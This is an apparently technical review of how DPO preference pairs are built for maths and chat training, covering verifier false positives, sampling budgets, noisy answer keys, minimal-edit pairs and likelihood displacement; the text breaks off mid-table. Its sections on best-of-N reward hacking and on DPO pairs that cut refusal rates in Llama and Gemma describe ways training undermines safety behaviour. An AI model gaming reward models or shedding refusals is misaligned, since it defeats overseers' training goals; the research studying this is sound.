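To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues sampled up to eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. In the two later groups, every earlier attempt had failed. Three mathematics PhDs read 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group each response came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

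| Share judged to be false positives (%) | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The share rises as predicted. With 100 responses per group, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 28% and 49%, but it could explain the difference between 28% and 35%. Only one person read each response, so we can't tell how often the readers would have agreed.

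Both model judges showed the same trend, but the DeepSeek model detected false positives at about half the human rate and the Qwen model at about a quarter. Filtering the data with judges like these would therefore leave many false positives in it.

The 28% in the easiest group is perhaps the most surprising figure. Under the formula above, the human results imply that e is between 0.12 and 0.2. That would be very high for accidental matches alone, but the model judges were also told to fail right answers with an unjustified jump in the reasoning, and the human readers may have applied a similar standard. Sampling only twice doesn't avoid such solutions, and sampling eight times increases their share by a limited amount. Qwen3-8B gave about three times as many pairs with eight samples as with two. Even if every extra pair came from a problem whose earlier attempts had all failed, the overall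 share of false positives would rise only from 28% to about 38%.

The readers checked ordinary samples, not PACE's corrections, which all come from problems whose first two attempts failed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the consistency filter brings the corrections' rate below the 35% to 49% range.

An independent study, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), supports the link between false positives and problem difficulty. People checked solutions step by step, ignoring slips that didn't matter. The false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct rose across benchmarks as the problems got harder. On AIME competition problems, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher rate than a maths model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made logical errors. GPT-4o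 and two open models were poor at spotting the flaws.

Wang and colleagues also found false positives at every sampling budget they tried. The rate was substantially higher when one sample with the right answer was enough to count a problem as solved than when a reward model picked the sample. Building pairs with a verifier is closer to the first case, because any response the verifier accepts can be used. Letting a reward model choose among the accepted responses might therefore help, though Wang and colleagues did not test this for training data.

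### Sampling widely and dropping the hard prompts

There is an obvious reply to the argument against large budgets. Sixteen samples give a usable estimate of each prompt's pass rate, so a script can drop the prompts on which the verifier accepted only one or two responses. In the example with 2,000 prompts, requiring at least 4 acceptances out of 16 changes the picture completely:

| Rule | Pairs | False positives among chosen responses |
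|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 675 | 16% |
| 16 samples | 1,806 | 24% |
| 16 samples, at least 4 accepted | 1,057 | 7% |

Compared with data from two samples, the filtered data contain more pairs and less than half the share of false positives, but they require eight times as much sampling. Rao and colleagues do not include such a baseline, so their experiments cannot show that large sampling budgets are harmful even with a simple filter.

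The nearest test is in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026), whose method, ConSelf, has no verifier. The model writes 15 programs for each coding problem, and a script runs them on test inputs without access to the correct outputs. The program whose outputs agree most with those of the others becomes the chosen response. ConSelf drops problems where the programs disagree a lot or all behave identically, and it gives more weight to pairs whose chosen program agrees more with the others.

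| Average score on coding benchmarks | Before training | DPO on all problems | ConSelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.5 | 33.7 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 61.6 | 60.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.6 | 71.8 | 74.4 |

Training on all the examples made two of the three models worse. With DeepSeek-Coder, ConSelf used 6,372 training examples instead of 46,734. Most of the benefit seems to come from the filter, at least for CodeLlama, where removing the filter lowered the score by 1.8 points and removing the weighting lowered it by 0.9. Disagreement also predicted difficulty well, and its correlation with the true pass rate was about −0.7 on the other two models. However, majority agreement is a much weaker check than a known answer, so filtering probably matters more here than it would with a verifier.

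A filter can also be too strict. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) built DPO pairs from seven answers per example and kept an example only if a large enough share of the answers agreed. A threshold of 0.5 worked best. A threshold of 0.8 left too little data, and at 0.3 errors started to lower the results.

Other work deliberately keeps the hard prompts. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, benefited significantly from using only prompts on which at least half the samples were wrong. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* keeps the hardest 70% of the prompts that can give a pair. If models learn the most from hard prompts, a filter that removes false positives by removing hard prompts also discards the most useful training data. None of these experiments tests the filter with DPO pairs from a maths verifier.

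### Replacing a fifth of the answers with "0"

Rao and colleagues also tested what happens when the known answers themselves are wrong. They replaced the answer to 20% of the training questions with "0" and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four rounds. The model's average score before training was 17.9.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final score with clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
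| N = 2 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 | 21.7 |
| N = 16 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| PACE | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 22.2 |

PACE had the highest final score and was the only method to improve in every round. But the noise lowered the score by 1.8 points for PACE and 1.6 for N = 16, so PACE's lead comes from its better score on clean data, not from greater resistance to noise.

The paper also reports a noise hit rate, which is how often a method found a response matching a false "0". The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

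| Method | Pairs, clean answers | Pairs, 20% corrupted | Noise hit rate | Pairs that reward a false "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 4,221 | 3,722 | 4.3% | 9% |
| N = 16 | 15,719 | 14,823 | 28.1% | 15% |
| PACE | 6,159 | 5,317 | 4.9% | 7% |

The hit rate appears to be a share of the 8,000 corrupted questions. For N = 16, 28.1% of 8,000 is 2,248, and adding four-fifths of the clean pairs gives 14,823, which matches the reported total. For the other methods, the same calculation comes within two pairs of the total. So as a share of the training data, bad pairs are less than twice as common at N = 16 as at N = 2, a much smaller difference than the one between the hit rates.

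Repeated sampling is enough to explain how often the false answer appears, though Rao and colleagues describe heavy sampling as an "adversarial miner" of the verifier's errors. If each sample has a 2.2% chance of ending in 0, the false answer appears at least once in 4.3% of two-sample sets and about 30% of sixteen-sample sets.

PACE's checks worked well here. Nearly all of the 8,000 corrupted questions must have reached the correction step, where the model was prompted to produce reasoning that ended in 0. Only around 50 corrections ending in a false "0" passed the checks, since PACE had about 392 hits and the two initial samples alone would give about 344.

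The result for N = 2 is harder to explain. It had the lowest hit rate but by far the worst final score. If false positives were the main cause of damage, it should have had the best score. Rao and colleagues attribute this to too little training signal, but N = 2 lost only 499 pairs (12%) to the corruption, while PACE lost 14% and kept improving. They don't report the spread of these scores, so the N = 2 result could come from an unlucky run.

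The experiment also includes cases that the proposition doesn't cover, because the proposition assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. When the stored answer is a false "0", the verifier rejects every correct solution, and the resulting pair can teach the model to prefer the false answer to a correct one.

### How far does one kind of noise generalise?

The effect of wrong answers depends a lot on where they come from, and a constant "0" has little to do with the question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of wrong answer. When the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, it earned 149% more reward during training than it did with correct answers, because it already tended to make those mistakes. It was then about 9% less accurate on MATH-500 than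 with clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training on random integers pushed accuracy lower still, below that of the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang found that accuracy in this kind of training fell steadily as the share of answers that were actually wrong grew, starting with a loss of 1.5% when a tenth were wrong. Earlier studies had concluded that such training tolerates wrong answers well, but when Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset from that work, at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. They also checked 600 real examples from a dataset of database queries and corrected the 62% that had errors. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

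If a stored answer is a mistake the model often makes, a small sampling budget gives much less protection. Suppose 30% of samples match the wrong answer. The chance of at least one match is then 51% with two samples and nearly 100% with sixteen, so the ratio between these chances falls from about 6.5 to 2. PACE's filter would probably be weaker too, since the model could write reasoning that does lead it to the wrong answer. The "0" experiment is reasonable evidence about arbitrary errors in the answer key, but weak evidence about plausible ones. Zhu and Kang's results come from reinforcement learning, and DPO may behave differently.

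### When a reward model does the choosing

With a reward model, the sampling budget does affect the risk on a fixed prompt. The rule takes the highest-scoring of N responses, and a response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As N grows, the search finds more extreme errors. Over-optimisation occurs when true quality falls while the score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation in terms of data: a reward model can be accurate on typical responses but inaccurate on those that selection favours.

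Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N sampling succeeds if the top score among the correct responses beats the top score among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The top score of n draws is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 ln n). With few samples the means decide the contest, and with many samples the spreads do. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the two top scores equal gives the approximate turning point:

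$$n^{*}=e^{g^{2}/2},\qquad g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

Suppose the reward model's scores for correct responses average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for wrong ones average 0. The turning point is at about 7 samples if the wrong responses' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. A small change in the reward model can make the same number of samples safe or harmful. The formula is only a first approximation, and it leaves out how many of the responses are correct.

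Yano and colleagues used six leading reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, so the conditions for accuracy to fall as N grows are common. Depending on the setting, accuracy improved slowly, levelled off or fell. They propose stopping sampling when the scores so far suggest that accuracy has peaked. Stopping early raised accuracy and used fewer samples where over-optimisation occurred, but did not improve accuracy elsewhere.

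Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true reward can switch between rising and falling at most once as N grows. In a synthetic test, they made the reward model misleading only for the top 5% of responses. From around 50 samples onwards, choosing at random with a preference for high scores gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest. The best strength for this preference depends on the reward model's errors, so setting it requires some examples with trustworthy scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise finds that, with an imperfect reward model, there is a best strength for each N.

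Another remedy is to lower the scores of responses when those scores are uncertain, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls pessimism. Its analysis also shows that drawing more samples brings diminishing returns even with a perfect selection rule. If true rewards are normally distributed, drawing 256 samples instead of 16 increases the best sample's lead over the average by only about 60%.

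These results concern picking an answer to show a user, but picking the chosen response in a preference pair by the same rule has the same weakness. That weakness may not have been the main problem in Xiao and colleagues' experiment with 400 samples, since changing only the rejected response restored performance. The winner's curse also applies to rejected responses, because the lowest of 400 scores may belong to a decent response that the reward model badly underrates.

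## Should the chosen response be a small edit of the failed one?

A corrected solution can repeat most of the failed one and change only the mistake. Such a pair identifies more precisely what the model should change, but training on it can also lower the probability of the corrected response along with the failed one. In the main controlled experiment on this question, lightly revised answers gave the largest gain of any dataset under one loss function, but almost no gain under DPO on one version of the test.

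### The case for fewer differences

DPO compares the log-probabilities of two whole responses, and each log-probability is a sum over tokens. In the pen problem, a failed solution starts with 4 × 3 = 12 and continues with 20 + 12 = 32. Its correction starts the same way and continues with 20 − 12 = 8. The shared opening has the same log-probability in both, so it cancels out of the loss. Training can lower the loss only by making the model more likely to subtract, or less likely to add, after that opening.

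Suppose instead that the chosen solution is a separate sample that uses bullet points and ends with a friendly remark. The model can then lower the loss by using more bullet points, without improving its arithmetic. Accidental differences partly average out over many pairs, but consistent ones remain, for example if correct solutions tend to be shorter.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe learning from preference pairs as a credit assignment problem, because the more two responses differ in irrelevant ways, the harder it is to learn which difference made one better. They recommend "minimally contrastive" pairs.

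Rao and colleagues make the same case for PACE, and they measured how similar the two responses in each pair are. They took 1,000 pairs from PACE and 1,000 from sampling with N = 16, and used a sentence encoder to turn each response into a vector. They then calculated the cosine similarity within each pair, which is 1 when both vectors point the same way. PACE's pairs averaged about 0.95, while the pairs from sixteen samples were spread over lower values. They conclude that PACE's pairs force the model to learn fine logical differences. They also found that random rejected responses gave a lower score.

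The cosine similarity is weak evidence that the pairs are small edits. Two solutions to the same problem share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which is enough to make their vectors similar even if they have no steps in common. PACE also prompts the model for a complete new solution, not an edit of the failed one.

### The CLAIR experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the idea with a method called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

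The CLAIR pairs and the three comparison datasets all use the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The overlap column shows the share of all tokens in a pair that appear in both responses, and the last column shows the number of single-character edits needed to turn one response into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
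| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers from other models | The other one | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

GPT-4 Turbo judged the two Llama answers, while the off-policy pairs came with existing judgements. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that CLAIR has the best contrasts by a wide margin, but two ordinary samples from the same model are almost as similar to each other as a CLAIR pair. The revisions are also not very small. In the paper's example, Llama miscounts the Parisian restaurants in a table as two. The revision corrects the number to three, but it also adds an unrelated remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

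They trained Llama on each dataset with several losses, including APO-zero, which they designed. Each run lasted 18 passes with β = 0.1, and they tested the model after every pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of hard questions with known answers. Before training, the model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the gain in percentage points at the best of the 18 checkpoints.

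| Dataset | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 4.65 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The 7.65-point gain closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo on the June questions. With plain DPO, however, Llama gained only 0.55 points on those questions from CLAIR pairs, compared with 4.00 from pairs of its own answers. On the August questions, DPO did about equally well with both datasets, and CLAIR's lead with APO-zero shrank to 0.6 points.

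All these gains are inflated because each comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the test itself. Averaged over the checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.9 points in June and 4.4 in August, while on-policy pairs with their best loss gained 1.6 and 3.1. On AlpacaEval 2, on-policy pairs gained more, up to 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for CLAIR with APO-zero.

The comparison between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred is the best evidence that irrelevant differences do harm. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both datasets, yet training on Stronger Preferred with DPO or APO-zero made the model worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone improved the model's score on the August questions by 5.05 points with Stronger Preferred and 2.70 with CLAIR. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers were therefore good training examples, and the harm came from pairing them with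 Llama's answers in a contrastive loss.

### A loss that treats the two responses separately

DPO depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. APO-zero gives each reward its own term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)\big)+\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A response has an implicit reward of zero when it is exactly as likely as it was under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen response's reward rises or the rejected response's reward falls. Each term of the loss is steepest at zero reward and flattens as the response's probability moves away from its original value.

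At the start of training, both rewards are zero, and APO-zero pushes in the same direction as DPO. Their effects differ later. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 40, while the chosen one's hasn't changed. APO-zero now pushes the rejected response down at 7% of the initial strength, but still pushes the chosen response up at full strength. DPO gives both pushes the same weight, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, so it barely raises the chosen response.

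D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also designed APO-down, a loss that lowers the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one even more. This makes sense when the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones. APO-down was their best loss for the off-policy pairs, where weaker models than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the chosen responses. On CLAIR's pairs, where the chosen responses are better than the model's own, even the best APO-down checkpoint was worse than the model before this training.

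On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, DPO's implicit rewards were high at first, like APO-zero's, and then fell towards the low rewards of APO-down. CLAIR may have done so poorly with DPO on the June questions because training ended up making good revisions less likely.

### How a chosen response becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. The loss is the same whether training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 7, or raises the chosen one's by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3.

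The gradient shows when displacement happens. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Leaving out a common positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\;\propto\;\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\;\propto\;g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2$$

The gap always widens, because the first change minus the second is the squared length of g_c − g_r. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². That requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. In the table, the chosen response's gradient has length 1.

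| Length of rejected gradient | Cosine between gradients | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.6 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, since many of the same parameter changes affect both. But similarity alone isn't enough, as the last row shows, where the gradients are nearly identical and equally long and the probability of each response barely changes.

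This may also explain why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw the revision's probability rise and then fall during DPO training. A log-probability usually has a larger gradient when the text is improbable. The revision starts out less probable than the model's own answer, so its gradient is probably larger, and its probability rises at first. As training makes the rejected answer improbable, that answer's gradient grows and begins to lower the revision's probability.

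Displacement is still an active research topic. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that a policy can rank pairs correctly without generating better responses, because both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

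### Where the probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked for these other responses in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt and one-token responses to keep the setting simple.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. The preferred answer also lost probability when the two answers were opposites, but this was harmless. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes"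 to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, mostly in favour of variants such as lowercase "yes".

Their explanation is that a model represents each token as a vector, and training moves the output in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the subtraction removes much of it. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may favour an unrelated or opposite word.

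For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings, the vectors a model computes at each position before predicting the next token. If H_c and H_r are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above but uses embeddings instead of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability.

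Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two general instruction datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two responses' final embeddings predicted displacement. PACE's cosine of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence about whether its corrections lose probability. Rao and colleagues train on these corrections with plain DPO and don't track their log-probabilities when analyzing the training.

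In pairs with a high CHES score, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Inner products between hidden embeddings are mostly positive, so a longer rejected response raises the score. For corrected maths solutions, the riskiest pairs may be those with a short correction of a long, rambling failure.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can undo safety training. For each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked between the two. More than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

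After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

Adding a supervised term for the chosen responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and clearly raised the refusal rate. This filter still worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. It mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was.

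The refusal result is less worrying for maths, because a verifier ensures that each pair has one right solution and one wrong one, so no pair is the equivalent of two refusals. However, a correction can differ from the failed answer by a single sign, and the model's hidden embeddings may not separate the two as clearly as they separate a refusal from a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues did not test such pairs. They also note that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

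### Remedies in the loss

The simplest remedy is to add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, as Pang and colleagues did in their iterative training on GSM8K. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the term's weight, α, is hard to set. With the term added, the upward push on the chosen response is βw + α, where w is the DPO weight. If β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term is 20 times as strong as DPO's push at the start of training, and its share grows as w shrinks. Setting α too low doesn't fix the problem, but setting it too high turns training into imitation of the chosen responses.

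That calculation assumes the term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. If it averages them instead, its weight on a 200-token solution falls from 1 to 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. The same α can therefore make the term dominate training or barely affect it.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model, and is otherwise the same as ordinary DPO. It subtracts λ · max(0, −r̂(x, y_c)) from the reward gap inside the loss. If the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 7, then with β = 0.1 and λ = 5 the penalty raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.974. In a small artificial example, Cho and colleagues found that this stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but sometimes didn't raise it.

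Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r|x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r|x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)$$

With λ = 0.5, the mixture can never fall below half the rejected response's original probability, so any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. For a single pair, this also means the chosen response can't lose more than half its probability as long as the loss keeps falling.

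The bound is quite strict for long responses. Once the rejected response's log-probability has dropped by 3, the downward push on it is only about 5% of what DPO would apply with the same weight. Bounded-DPO then mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which seems reasonable if that response is a sound correction but risky if it is a false positive.

Cho and colleagues compared the four losses on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and on GSM8K.

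| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but it beat the next-best loss by less than a point, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Adding the likelihood term to DPO gave slightly worse results than plain DPO on GSM8K, although it had helped a lot in Pang and colleagues' experiment with a much larger model.

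*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f below 1, which weakens the effect of the rejected response's gradient, g_r, on the chosen response. The chosen and rejected gradients had a positive inner product in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs checked, so a smaller f should usually make the chosen response more likely. However, it also narrows the gap between the two responses.

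Llama-3-8B trained with DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 had a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen test responses, compared with 19.0 after DPO, a difference of 1.4 nats per token. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Answer quality improved less consistently. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of 10, DPO got 6.51, while DPO-Shift got 6.74 with f = 0.9, 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. A high probability for the chosen responses isn't enough if the model no longer learns to avoid the rejected ones.

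A later comparison was less favourable to DPO-Shift. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained the small model Pythia-410M on 5,000 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and measured how log-probabilities changed.

| Loss | Gap | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
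| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO pulls each response's implicit reward towards a fixed target. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO reduces the push against a rejected response once the model already gives it a low probability. In the version shown, the push is almost at full strength when the response's average token probability is 0.2 and below a tenth of full strength when it is 0.05.

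They argue that further lowering the probability of an already improbable response does little to teach the preference, and instead shifts probability from everything else to the outputs the model already favours. The two losses with the widest gaps also did the most damage to unrelated responses. The remedies seem to work on this measure, but the evidence that they produce better answers is weaker. None of these experiments used pairs made by correcting a model's own failed maths solutions.

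### Correcting one step

A more radical way to remove irrelevant differences is to compare only the failed step with its replacement. The prompt, earlier steps and any observations become shared context, and the pair ends after that step. When two whole solutions share an opening, it already cancels out of the loss. Ending the pair early also removes everything after the correction, such as a different layout or a longer conclusion.

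*BOUND*'s rewritten search steps are pairs of this kind. *AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for agents that follow written route instructions through a building using camera images. When a separate monitoring model detects signs that the agent has gone off track, a person supplies a direction or a target in the image. To build a pair, the method returns to the last point that the monitor classified as on track. It uses the person's correction as the chosen decision and the agent's original output in the same situation as the rejected one.

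Their loss uses only the tokens of the corrected decision and averages their log-probabilities, so a longer answer doesn't automatically get more weight. It also has a likelihood term for the chosen decision, which should counteract displacement.

With human help available during the test, the agent's success rate rose from 75.5% of routes before this training to 76.2% after it on one benchmark, and from 65.6% to 66.3% on another. These gains are small, and part of them may come from further training of the component that carries out the movements. Human help probably also hides some of the benefit, because a person can also rescue an agent that hasn't had this training.

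Liu, Wang and colleagues describe related navigation methods that choose what to compare in other ways. AeroDPO rewinds a flight simulator and intervenes to create preference pairs about avoiding collisions. SACA looks for where a failed route departs from a valid one, so that the correct part of the route isn't treated as a mistake.

Step-level pairs depend on finding the right step. The mistake is obvious in the pen problem, but in a long proof the first visible error may follow from a poor choice much earlier, and correcting only the visible error would train the model on the wrong step. A verifier that checks only final answers can't confirm a replacement step on its own, so the model has to finish the solution from there. Training can also change the probability of the shared opening, even though the loss doesn't act on it directly, because the model uses the same parameters for the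 opening and the step.

### Can both arguments be right?

The two arguments are compatible. A small edit makes the difference between the responses a clearer signal of what to improve, while displacement concerns how the chosen response's probability changes as training widens the gap between their probabilities. CLAIR's results on the June questions fit this well, since training on the same pairs raised the score by 0.55 points with DPO and by 7.65 with a loss that separately raises the chosen response's probability. The difference was much smaller on the August questions, so it is hard to say how much the choice of loss matters.

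It also matters whether the two responses are similar in wording or in quality. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by how far apart their quality ratings were. Results got worse as the ratings got closer. The chosen responses from pairs with nearly equal ratings were still useful for supervised fine-tuning, so they were not bad responses.

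A sound correction is much better than the wrong solution it fixes but differs little from it in wording. Huang and Goyal selected similar pairs, with a large reward gap relative to the difference between the texts. If the correction is unsound, the two solutions may also be close in quality, and there is then little reason to use the pair.

The sensible next step for PACE would be to keep the corrections and add one of these safeguards. Checking whether a safeguard is needed would take almost no extra compute, because DPO already computes the chosen response's log-probability at every training step.

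## How good must the chosen response be, and which failures should be rejected?

A chosen response can improve a model even if it is no better than what the model already writes. In several experiments, training a model with DPO on pairs of responses from weaker models raised its scores, although supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses lowered them. Better chosen responses still help, mostly on chat benchmarks. The rejected response matters too, because training against a response to one prompt can make the model less likely to give that response to other prompts where it would be correct.

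### The policy that a set of pairs implies

Pan and colleagues worked out which policy minimises the DPO loss for a given collection of pairs. Let π_c(y|x) be the share of chosen responses to prompt x that are y, and π_r(y|x) the same share among the rejected responses. If the two sides of each pair are independent draws, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

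Independence means that the chosen response in a pair gives no information about which response was rejected. For two responses a and b, the data then contain "a beats b" with frequency π_c(a)π_r(b) and "b beats a" with frequency π_c(b)π_r(a), so the odds that a wins are [π_c(a)/π_r(a)] / [π_c(b)/π_r(b)]. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce these odds, which requires β log(π/π_ref) to equal log(π_c/π_r) plus a constant.

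Pan and colleagues stress that this result does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Independence makes that assumption true anyway, with log(π_c/π_r) as the reward, but this reward may be only weakly related to how good a response is.

Suppose a model's responses to a prompt are good, average or bad, and β = 1. The table changes only the rejected responses.

| | Good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
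| Reference policy | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Chosen responses | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Rejected responses, mixed | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Best policy with mixed rejected responses | 65% | 31% | 3% |
| Rejected responses, mostly bad | 10% | 10% | 80% |
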